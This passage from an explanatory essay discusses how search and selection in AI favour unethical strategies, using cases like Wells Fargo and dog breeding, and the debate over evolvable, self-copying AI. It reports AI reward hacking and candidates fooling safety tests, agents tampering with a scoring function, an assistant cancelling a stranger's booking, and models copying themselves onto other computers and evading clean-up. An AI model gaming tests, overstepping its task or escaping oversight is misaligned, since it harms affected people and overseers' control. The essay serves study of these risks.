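Beale and colleagues describe their model as deliberately oversimplified, and its conclusion depends on unethical strategies having an advantage. Some wrongdoing is unprofitable. If unethical strategies averaged half a standard deviation less than the others instead of more, with the same spread, the search of a million strategies would pick an unethical one about 0.08% of the time, well below the 1% chance of a random pick. In that case, a wider search makes an unethical winner less likely. Extra variation among unethical strategies could eventually outweigh their lower average, but with normal returns and no extra variation, the sign of Δ determines whether a wider search raises or lowers the chance of an unethical winner.

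The assumption that strategies are independent is another weak point. Two pricing rules that differ by a penny will earn about the same, so a million variants may offer far fewer than a million separate chances to find something extreme. The preprint illustrates this with an artificial function evaluated at about 10,000 points, where extreme values are independent only between points at least 10 to 20 steps apart. The 10,000 evaluations are therefore equivalent to roughly 500 to 1,000 independent strategies. Applying the principle requires this effective number, because the raw count of candidates will usually exaggerate the risk.

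Many searches also proceed in rounds rather than as one large draw. In evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, each round builds on what scored well in the last, which is how the dirt-hiding controller spread through its whole population. The model may understate the danger for these methods because it assumes that the share of unethical strategies, η, is fixed, when it actually changes as the search proceeds.

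When scores are pass-or-fail, a wider search doesn't raise the expected share of passing attempts that are cheats. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts cheat and always pass, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. About 5% of the passing attempts are then cheats, whether the model makes a hundred attempts or a million. If the task is so hard that honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, about half the passes are cheats. Task difficulty therefore matters more here than the width of the search, which fits the finding that some models that almost never reward hacked began to do so on harder tasks.

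Knowing the error's tail is not enough to tell whether a search is safe, because the results about error also depend on the error being independent of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, all errors have light tails and average zero, but they affect only mediocre candidates. The highest scores therefore come from mediocre candidates with large errors, and hard selection brings the true value back to the ordinary average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, construct a case where large errors tend to accompany low true value. Selecting hard on the score then pushes the true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

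### If fines enter the objective

An obvious remedy is to subtract the expected penalty from the score. AI systems might respond to this better than people do. *‘Hard AI Crime’* argues that an AI trader built to maximise a measure of gains and losses fits the rational actor that deterrence theory assumes better than a human does.

However, pricing the penalty perfectly only removes the advantage of unethical strategies. It doesn't remove the strategies. In the worked example, Δ falls to zero and the search picks an unethical strategy 1% of the time, exactly as often as a random pick would. Getting below that requires a penalty larger than the expected cost to the company, or a rule that excludes unethical strategies outright. Beale and colleagues suggest explicit rejection for very large searches. (Another option is to stop looking for the single highest score, as a quantilizer does by choosing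 at random among the top-scoring fraction.)

Including the expected fine in a strategy's return can lead the search to favour concealment. Suppose an unethical strategy earns 6 and carries a fine of 10 if the regulator discovers it. With an 80% chance of discovery, the expected fine is 8 and the strategy loses 2 overall. A variant that cuts the chance of discovery to 30% has an expected fine of 3 and gains 3 overall, so the search would prefer it. Ofria's filter had much the same effect on his digital organisms, although it deleted them rather than fining them.

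The company's estimate of the penalty is an imperfect proxy. A wide search will tend to find strategies whose penalties the company has underestimated, for the same reason that it tends to find candidates that score well partly by luck. Fines can still reduce the problem considerably, but the company would be unwise to assume that a strategy is acceptable because the search still selects it after fines are taken into account.

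### Evidence from training

The clearest experimental evidence concerns proxies rather than ethics. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large AI model's "gold" score instead. They trained smaller models, the proxies, to predict which answers it would score higher, and then optimised a language model against those imperfect predictions. They used two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Under both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

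For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − b·d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The quantity d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and drops below its starting level after d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data held up better as the search widened. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the fall, because under it a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value.

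The experiment used GPT-3 models in 2022, and its "true" objective was another model's rating. It shows that optimising harder for a flawed score can make results worse, but it had no equivalent of a fine, a victim or a forbidden strategy.

Kwa and colleagues looked for fat tails in the scores of two reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The scores seemed mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous and they could search only a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value shouldn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice. They also warn that future rewards could have fatter tails.

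Beale and colleagues support the unethical optimization principle with proofs and simulations, but not with measurements of trained systems. The higher rate of exploits in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with selection favouring such strategies, but it compares two kinds of training rather than a narrow search and a wide one. A direct test would run the same search at several widths, have people classify the winning strategies as ethical or unethical, and check whether the unethical share grows as predicted from the tail of the scores.

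## Does selection raise moral problems that ordinary engineering does not?

Scores and targets led to wrongs that nobody had asked for long before computers ran searches, so selection in AI may create new moral problems or only move old ones to a new place. Eiben and colleagues think it creates new ones. In their view, every existing worry about robots still applies when engineers build an evolutionary system instead of a robot, and evolution adds others. It produces many failures for each success, and it sometimes makes large, unpredictable jumps when an existing feature takes on a new use. They had physical robots in mind, but most of their reasons apply to any search.

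Several arguments could support a conclusion like theirs. One way to test them is to look at older cases where people created some pressure, got a result they hadn't intended and had to answer for it. An argument that applies equally well to a bank or a kennel doesn't show that selection in AI is special.

### Sales quotas, show dogs and medicines

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, gave its branch staff targets for selling extra products to existing customers. Thousands of employees met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't requested. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016) gives the bank's own estimate that customers may not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* lists what the bank admitted when it settled in 2020. The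 top managers of its branch network knew of the practices as early as 2002, and knew that the targets were making them more common. They kept the targets anyway and came to see the abuses as a "necessary byproduct" of higher sales.

Holding individuals to account proved harder. The former chief executive agreed to a ban and a $17.5 million penalty, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Issues Notice of Charges*. In January of last year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which regulates national banks, also found that a risk officer had failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive scheme and that two auditors had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct. All three appealed and then settled. The auditors' penalties fell from $8.5 million to $150,000 and the risk officer's from $10 million to nothing, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its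 last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The risk officer's settlement also replaced the decision against her, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). The OCC told Banking Dive that all its actions were warranted.

Dog breeding is a more literal case of selection, and some breeds have health problems that no breeder was trying to produce. Breeders of bulldogs and pugs chose parents with flat faces, and the skull shortened more than the soft tissue inside it, so many of these dogs now struggle to breathe. Purebred Dalmatians inherit a gene that puts too much uric acid in their urine and can cause bladder stones.

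Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, is probably the best-known drug with an unforeseen effect. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and around 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations before its maker withdrew it in 1961.

### Nobody considered the strategy

An engineer who designs a feature has to think about it, and so has a chance to notice that it would cheat or injure somebody. A search can produce the same feature without anyone having that chance. If a search for profitable insurance prices sets a higher price for "Mohammed Smith" than for "John Smith", perhaps nobody ever decided to discriminate.

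Thalidomide shows that harms nobody considered are not new. But a drug's side effect happens in a body, while charging by name or faking a test log is conduct that, among people, somebody would have to choose. The bank is therefore the closer parallel, and there too no executive had to invent the tricks that staff used. It differs from the AI case because every fake account still passed through an employee who could see that it was fake.

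Those employees could object, and many did. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020), which contains allegations rather than findings, describes a 2010 complaint warning two executives that the targets would "force the staff to cheat". It also alleges that complaints to the bank's ethics line rose every year from 2006 to 2014, and that about 35% of branch staff left each year. Executives could ignore these warnings, but they did receive them. Selecting among a population of robot controllers produces no such complaints. Language models weaken this contrast a little, since o3 told METR that its plan didn't fit the user's intention, though only when asked.

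A search therefore seems different in kind from a quota, because it removes the person who might refuse to carry out a wrong. A defender of ordinary engineering could answer that somebody can still examine the winning strategy before using it. Drug developers, for example, don't have to predict every side effect from a chemical formula, because they can run trials. On this view, the search only postpones the weighing of wrongs from design to release, and a company that releases a strategy without examining it is negligent in a familiar way.

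This answer works well for a pricing rule, which takes effect only after a manager approves it. It works less well for an agent that makes up a new strategy for each task. The assistant that cancelled a stranger's pilates booking did this, and the stranger lost their place before anyone could review the strategy.

### Selection is blind to whatever the objective omits

Eiben and colleagues use the term "maladaptation risk" for the danger that robots evolve traits that help with their task but harm people. They imagine robots that dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. Both behaviours would score well if the objective measured only how much building material the robots collected.

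Ordinary designers leave things out too. What selection adds is that an omitted harm can grow from one generation to the next. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is any trait, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. This version assumes that offspring resemble their parents.

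Suppose a breeder has four dogs and rates their difficulty in breathing from 0 to 10. Two have flat faces and score 6 and 4. The others have longer muzzles and score 1 each, so the average is 3. The breeder, who cares only about faces, breeds two puppies from each flat-faced dog and none from the others. The covariance between breathing difficulty and number of offspring is 2, and the average number of offspring is 1, so the average difficulty rises by 2, to 5. Breathing got worse, even though the breeder did not select for it, because breathing difficulty was correlated with flat faces.

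The equation also shows that "blind" is slightly misleading. If a harm is unrelated to the score, selection doesn't change it, apart from chance. Thalidomide's effect on embryos probably had little to do with how well it helped adults sleep, so choosing the better sedative wouldn't have made the drug more dangerous. If healthy dogs had won more prizes, selection would have improved their breathing even if nobody had mentioned it. Leaving a harm out of the score is worrying when doing the harm saves time, money or effort, as cutting up somebody's tyres might for someone who needs rubber quickly. Such cases are common.

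The same equation covers dogs and robot controllers, so the difference here is one of degree. A good objection is that a breeder chooses by eye and can change her mind when she sees a puppy gasping, even if the breed standard doesn't mention breathing. A program that calculates a score can't take account of anything its designers left out. Human judges do have this advantage, but it protected the dogs less than one might hope. For more than a century, breeders have been able to hear bulldogs struggling to breathe, and many went on choosing flat faces.

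### Does rewarding a wrong count as intending it?

Many philosophers think it matters morally whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it. The usual example is a pair of wartime bombers. One kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. The other bombs a weapons factory, knowing that civilians next door will die. Both foresee the deaths, but only the first intends them, because the plan depends on them. If the civilians survived, the first bomber's plan would fail, while the second's would still work, with less harm than expected. According to the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, the second bombing might be permissible if the military gain is large enough, but the first is wrong even then.

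Setting an objective can fall on either side of this line, or on neither, depending on what the designer knows and when. If the insurer's managers ask for the most profitable prices and it never occurs to them that the search could discriminate, they neither intend nor foresee the discrimination, though they may still be to blame for not thinking of it. If they know that such searches often find discriminatory rules and run one without any safeguard, they foresee a wrong of that kind. They still don't intend it, because they would be just as happy with the same profit from a fair rule.

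The position changes once they have seen the winning rule. If they understand that it earns more by charging people called Mohammed a higher price, and they adopt it for that reason, they intend the higher price as their means of making money. A manager might protest that he only intends to charge what the model recommends, and that the effect on Muslims is a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. By the same reasoning, the first bomber could say that he only needs the civilians to look dead until the war is over, which few people find convincing.

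Reward hacking is usually different because it defeats the designer's purpose. A company that wants a clean office can't intend its robot to hide dirt as a means of cleaning. But it could intend this if it made its money from the robot's test scores, for example by printing them on the box.

Wells Fargo shows how the same target can move from one category to the next. In 1998, when the bank began to put more weight on sales volume, its managers may not have foreseen the fraud. By 2002 they knew about it, but they kept the target. The fraud may also have been more than a byproduct. The OCC alleges that fake accounts inflated the number of products per household, a figure the bank showed investors and that helped its share price. The fake accounts also raised the sales total the bank used to set the next year's targets. If any executive was counting on them to keep the products-per-household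 figure high, the fraud was a means as well as a side effect. The facts the bank admitted don't settle whether any executive was.

None of this requires a new category for AI. Selection only makes the question come up more often, because a search runs in rounds and its designers can look at the results after any of them. Each time they see a wrong and let the search continue unchanged, it becomes harder for them to say they didn't foresee it.

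### The safety test becomes part of the objective

A designer who deletes candidates that fail a safety test selects for whatever passes it, including dangers the test misses. This happened with Ofria's fast-copying organisms.

A calculation shows why this is worse than an ordinary faulty test. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and a test catches 90 of them, the unsafe share falls from 10% to about 1%, which is an excellent result for a single inspection. But suppose the ten that remain also score well on the task, so that each leaves twice as many copies per round as a safe candidate, and the copies inherit whatever hid them from the test. After seven rounds there are 1,280 unsafe candidates for every 900 safe ones, and the same test detects none of the unsafe ones.

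Selection can produce behaviour that defeats a test without anyone having designed it to. This is a difference in kind from ordinary engineering, and probably the clearest one. Eiben and colleagues draw a similar contrast between cars, which stay as their makers built them, and evolving robots, which may adapt to whatever controls people impose. A car can also defeat a test, but only if someone designs it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because people had written software that recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted.

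The difference between selection and managing people is one of degree. Wells Fargo's staff altered customers' contact details so that customers wouldn't learn about unauthorised accounts and the bank's satisfaction surveys couldn't reach them. The bank's monitoring was also lax. The OCC alleges that in 2013 the bank looked for employees with at least 50 suspicious accounts in five months, or suspicious activity in more than 10% of the accounts they had opened over four months. It also alleges that, from July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed warning signs of "simulated funding" (moving a customer's money into a new account to make it look used), and that the bank investigated about three of them.

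The bank was also selecting which staff stayed. According to the same document, it dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales between 2011 and late 2016, and employees were much more likely to lose their jobs for missing the target than for cheating. Some honest staff must have left and some undetected cheats must have stayed, even if nobody changed their behaviour. People also worked out where the limits were, which added to the effect. A search can reach a similar result by trying enough variants, without anyone working out the limits.

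Designers can keep one test out of the search. If nobody uses its results to decide which candidates survive, selection does not favour candidates that fool it. The problem of candidates fooling tests therefore comes from how people use a test and not from selection alone. But it is difficult to keep a test separate for long. When a system fails that test, its developers will normally change something and try again, and the test's results then help determine which system is chosen.

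Drug companies face the same temptation. If a trial wrongly passes one useless drug in twenty, a company that tests twenty useless drugs can expect one to pass. A second, independent trial would pass that drug only one time in twenty. Regulators can insist on a second trial because each one involves new patients. To do the same, an AI developer would need fresh tests and the discipline not to use them too early.

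### The search outruns the people who write the rules

Rules tend to follow experience. Someone finds a new way to cheat, others notice, and eventually they make a rule against it. A fast search could find more ways to cheat before anyone had finished writing the first rule.

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, gives a deeper version of this worry. Delacroix argues that ethics is always unfinished, and that people revise their moral views partly because something surprises them enough to break a habit. Machines have no habits in that sense, so they would revise their views faster and by a different route. Slowing them down wouldn't be enough, because their views would also drift away from ours until we could no longer understand them. This argument is about machines that make moral judgements for themselves, and a search for profitable prices has no moral views to revise. But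 the argument still applies in one respect, because people need time, and sometimes a shock, to see that a rule is wrong or missing.

In two older cases, Wells Fargo's sales targets and Dalmatian breeding, people understood the problem and had years to act on it, but had reasons not to. This suggests that lack of time isn't the main obstacle. A Wells Fargo investigator called the abuses a "growing plague" in 2004. The OCC alleges that an internal report that same year recommended that the bank stop threatening to dismiss staff who missed their targets. The bank kept its sales goals until October 2016. In 1973 a geneticist crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer to restore the normal gene, and within a few generations the descendants looked like any other Dalmatian. The American Kennel Club didn't fully accept them until 2011.

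Speed therefore makes an old problem worse without creating a new one. A critic could reply that a large enough difference in degree can have the same effect as a difference in kind. The bank's abuses spread slowly enough for customers to complain, for the *Los Angeles Times* to investigate in 2013 and for regulators to step in while the fraud was still going on. If a search runs overnight and its results are in use by morning, none of that can happen in time.

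Part of the solution is to write rules that don't depend on the particular method of misconduct. "Do nothing with a customer's money or accounts without the customer's consent" covers simulated funding, unrequested debit cards and any new method the staff devise, so it doesn't need revising each time. But someone still has to check each new strategy against the rule, and no person could read a day's output from a system that runs millions of attempts.

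General rules can also be wrong. Delacroix points out that a system that learned its values from people's behaviour would tend to reinforce the status quo, because it would probably miss the significance of a rare act of civil disobedience. A search that scores candidates against today's values has a similar weakness, because it can push those values much further than people ever have, including to points where people would have changed their minds if they had reached them more slowly.

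### Candidates that might suffer

Selection throws away most of what it makes. One of the training methods described earlier creates more than a million altered copies of a model for each update and keeps none of them. This would matter morally if any of the copies could suffer.

Eiben and colleagues offer two reasons why people might come to feel that evolving robots deserve protection. The robots reproduce, as living things do, and they result from evolution and not only from human design. If people started to see them as a form of life, shutting down their evolution might feel more like killing something than switching off a machine. These reasons are weak on their own, because bacteria also reproduce and evolve, and few people think it wrong to kill them with disinfectant. Eiben and colleagues also warn that robots could evolve big eyes or appealing sounds that make people reluctant to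 switch them off, so our feelings about a robot may be a poor guide to what it is owed.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, starts from welfare instead. The argument is that sentience comes in degrees, that reinforcement learning resembles an important part of how animals learn, and that this part is relevant to how well an animal's life goes. It follows that even simple learning programs deserve a very small amount of moral consideration. The resemblance is fairly precise. Many such programs learn from a prediction error:

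δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has received, V(s) is the value it predicted for its previous situation, V(s′) is the value it predicts for its new one, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Neuroscientists have found that bursts of dopamine in the brain follow much the same pattern.

Tomasik doesn't claim that this was an urgent problem in 2014. He guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per learning update than a program does, but a computer can make thousands of updates in the time the fly makes one. The programs on a graduate student's laptop might then matter about as much as one insect. He admits that he made up the number. EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners* explains that the paper inspired an advocacy group whose founders included several AI researchers.

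It's much harder to say what would count as suffering. Tomasik shows that it can't depend on the minus sign of a negative reward, even though negative reward looks like pain. If a program runs for a fixed length of time, adding the same large number to every reward makes them all positive and leaves its best course of action unchanged, and it would be strange if that addition ended its suffering. The method for training language models set out earlier is also unaffected by such a change, because it compares each attempt with the group's average. Scoring failures as −1 and successes as 0, instead of 0 and 1, lowers every score and the average by one, so the updates are the same.

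Treating reward numbers as welfare has even stranger results. *Artificial suffering and Pascal's mugging*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that a computer with more memory can store a larger reward, and each extra digit multiplies the largest number it can hold. The best thing anyone could do for the world would then be to run programs that give themselves enormous rewards. This is a good objection to counting rewards as happiness, but it doesn't refute Tomasik, who separates liking something from learning about it and doubts that the reward alone determines whether a program is suffering.

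In an evolutionary search, a controller that falls over in a simulation usually never receives its score, because the search calculates the score from outside, often after the run has ended. Tomasik's comparison with animal learning therefore fits a program that learns from rewards during its own run better than one that a search tries once and deletes. Any case for moral concern about the second kind would have to rest on what the program does while it runs, and deletion might not harm it at all.

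Whether selection differs in kind from ordinary engineering depends on whether any of the candidates can suffer, since a rejected drawing has no interests. Even if some can, selection would not differ in kind from dog breeding or from testing drugs on animals, where the animals that people reject or kill can clearly suffer. One possible objection is that suffering is harder to detect in a language model than in a dog. Dogs have nervous systems like ours and share our evolutionary history, so a yelp is good evidence of pain. A language model learned to write from people, so it could produce the words for pain whether or not it felt any.

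Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if people created AI systems that were like us in every morally relevant way, they would probably owe those systems more than they owe human strangers, because they would have brought the systems into existence. A discarded robot controller is far from meeting that condition. Some developers have begun to take seriously the general question of what people might owe AI systems, and Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025.

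Tomasik suggests borrowing the three principles that govern animal experiments: replace, reduce and refine. Researchers could use other methods where they work equally well, run fewer learning agents, and prefer rewards to punishments, although the puzzle about minus signs makes it unclear whether preferring rewards would achieve anything. Running fewer agents is the easiest to justify under uncertainty, because it saves computing power and a narrower search can be less likely to select an unethical strategy.

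## Does it matter whether people or open competition do the selecting?

In most of the cases so far, somebody chose the objective and decided which candidates to keep. Ofria's digital organisms, which spread by copying themselves, were an exception. If AI systems ever spread that way outside a laboratory, designers who disliked the result would have no objective to correct. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how close this is.

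### The argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies, and between armed forces, exposes AI to natural selection and will tend to make it selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without copying themselves, because companies build new models from old ones and imitate their rivals' successes.

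Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which lets them mate with the mother sooner, and they don't need to know anything about genes to do this.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's agents can do everything the law-abiding agents can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal. Hendrycks expects the less constrained agents to do better, so that careful developers lose ground to careless ones even if the careful ones succeed in building considerate systems.

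A small advantage is enough to make a rare behaviour common if it lasts. If 1% of commercial agents break the law when doing so is profitable, and this lets them spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation, they make up 54% of all agents after 50 generations. But if fines and lost customers make them spread 10% more slowly instead, they practically disappear. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of agent will become more common.

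### Domesticated AI

In their 2024 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody chooses which ones reproduce, but when somebody does, the outcome depends on what that person wants.

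Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are clearly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since AI systems that an army bred to kill efficiently would be fully domesticated and very dangerous.

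They also deny that market competition must erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

The comparison with airlines is only partly reassuring, because airline passengers are choosing for their own safety. The stranger who lost a pilates booking in Melbourne hadn't chosen the assistant that cancelled it, and couldn't punish its maker by switching to a competitor. Customers will probably select against AI that harms them, but protecting everyone else depends more on regulators and courts.

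### Breeders and ecosystems

On 20 April 2026, the journal PNAS published a warning about "evolvable AI" by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. They separate a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments suggest that cheating and parasitism can be expected in an ecosystem scenario, since even very simple self-copying programs have evolved both.

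Evolved systems could be dangerous without being clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. It also predicts that any system that copies itself efficiently will eventually take resources that people need.

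Müller and colleagues claim that current research is moving towards feral AI, not that AI has already gone feral. Boudry disputed this in a PNAS commentary on 2 July, condensed from a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses their example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-editing coding agents, and objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. That seems right, but some of those agents tampered with a scoring function, so controlling which agents reproduce doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour that gets them selected.

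Developers no longer do all the selecting, however. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, say that the many users, hobbyists and competitors who then shape it look less like farmers and more like an ecology. Boudry answers that they are still breeders, as were the countless medieval farmers who shaped crops with different tastes and no central plan. Varied tastes may even be safer, because they favour different traits and so make it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

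This is a good answer if selectors' tastes vary, but it works less well when they all want the same thing. Companies that sell advertising, for instance, all benefit from systems that hold people's attention, so even a thousand of them selecting independently could still produce much the same systems.

### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers select cows for milk, and producing more milk doesn't make a cow harder to control. Müller and colleagues think AI is different because developers select it for intelligence, and people control animals largely by being more intelligent than they are. Developers who keep choosing the most intelligent systems might therefore be unintentionally selecting for the ability to evade human control.

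Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any person without being harder to control. He concludes that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while a model that can run commands and edit files has many more ways to interfere with the people supervising it, whether or not it desires anything.

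Boudry and Friederich suspect it is circular to argue that a system that isn't already selfish could evolve to deceive its breeders, because it would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. They add that deception would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's digital organisms are a counterexample to the first objection, because they evolved to fool his test without having any aims. But they support the second, because Ofria noticed the problem and fixed it. He could do so because he controlled the computer they ran on.

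*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which PNAS published alongside Boudry's commentary, argues that as AI systems grow more complex, nobody will understand what happens inside them, so people will have to judge them by their "phenotype", the behaviour they show. This raises a different difficulty, because tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure.

Testing before release can miss rare failures that will happen every day in use. Suppose a model fails disastrously on one task in 100,000. A developer who runs 10,000 realistic tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before release, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tests, and those tests would have to resemble the tasks customers set.

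In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is "not without risk" but says that breeders have always worked this way. They chose animals and plants for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and his paper with Friederich mentions that potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous. This shows that people can manage without understanding how breeding works, but not that the same approach will be equally safe for AI. A farmer who grew a poisonous potato could lose a crop and perhaps make a village ill. A model with a hidden fault may have millions of users before anyone finds the fault, and every copy will have it.

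### If some of them escaped

Both sides agree that self-copying AI in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks it will plausibly happen at some point, by accident or through malice. They disagree about how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues compare trying to remove such systems to using antibiotics, where the survivors of an incomplete treatment are those best able to resist it.

Suppose a million copies of an AI agent are running on other people's computers, and 100 of them happen to be elusive, meaning hard to detect. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 elusive ones. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second clean-up leaves about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 elusive ones. The elusive share has risen from 0.01% to 96% in two rounds, and a third clean-up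 would miss nearly half of all the copies.

Boudry accepts the mechanism but expects an arms race rather than human defeat. Computer viruses are the closest parallel he can find to feral AI, and people have fought them for decades without a true catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that people would have well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because the viruses copy themselves without mutating. Humans make most of the improvements, and they need time and can go to prison. A long record of coping with viruses that people wrote therefore doesn't show that people could cope with ones that evolved. Even a parasite that doesn't wipe out its hosts can also kill a great many of them, as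 smallpox did.

How soon any of this could happen depends partly on whether AI can copy itself. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and another in which language models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. They concede that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Evolution would also require the copies to differ in ways their descendants inherit, and some to spread faster because of those differences. A language model that can rewrite its own instructions might produce this variation fairly easily, so the remaining steps could be small.

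Even then, an escaped system would start with the traits people had bred into it. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species go feral, adds that domestication often makes animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, though many still do. A docile model might therefore stay docile for a while after escaping, but how long would depend on whether docility helped it spread.

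### What precaution can justify

Because nobody can say how likely an ecosystem scenario is, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, in the form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it.

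They then go further and say that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome in that range. This leaves out the Rio Declaration's condition about cost. It also lets the most pessimistic expert determine the decision, however few colleagues agree.

Boudry's main objection is that precaution also harms people. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from the coal and gas that replaced nuclear power, and for blindness that vitamin-enriched rice could have prevented. He also claims that suspending AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots caused more clots than it avoided, because COVID also causes clots. But caution prevented harm in the case of thalidomide, which never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better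 evidence that it was safe.

Boudry does borrow a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for risks that are terrible and irreversible. He doubts that AI experts are the right people to identify these risks, because predicting a machine's motivations also requires knowledge of biology and psychology. This objection is weaker here because two of the three people he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

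A rough calculation shows when the disagreement about likelihood matters. A rule is worth having if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that chance the rule removes, L is the loss and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and the rule would halve the risk. A ban on releasing self-copying agents that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 50,000. A halt to all advanced AI development that cost $1 trillion would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 2%. An expert who put the risk at 0.1% and one who put it at 10% should both support the ban, but only the second should support the halt.

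The figures are invented, and permanently losing civilisation would cost far more than one year's output, which lowers both thresholds. But precaution is a stronger argument for cheap, narrow rules than for expensive, broad ones. This may be why the two sides agree on policy more than their exchange suggests. Boudry, who thinks the danger is overstated, also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

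### Controls on copying

In the earliest of the detailed proposals, from 2021, Eiben and colleagues suggested that evolving physical robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit the number made each day, test each new robot before release and stop reproduction altogether. People could also control the supply of an ingredient every robot needs, to prevent robots from reproducing elsewhere. Each robot would carry a data recorder like an aircraft's black box, because robots could more realistically escape control by avoiding surveillance than by building a secret factory.

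Software is harder to confine than robots, because building a robot takes a factory while copying a model takes only storage space and a connection. A developer who has published a model also can't recall the copies. Müller and colleagues nonetheless want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, according to their institute's announcement, "absolute and complete". This follows from their argument about resistance, since partial control selects for systems that can escape it. Complete central control would be extremely difficult to combine with openly available models.

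They propose treating variants of a model as genetic material as well. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, try to turn this into something an auditor could check. They would assess five properties of any AI system, including the software around the model:

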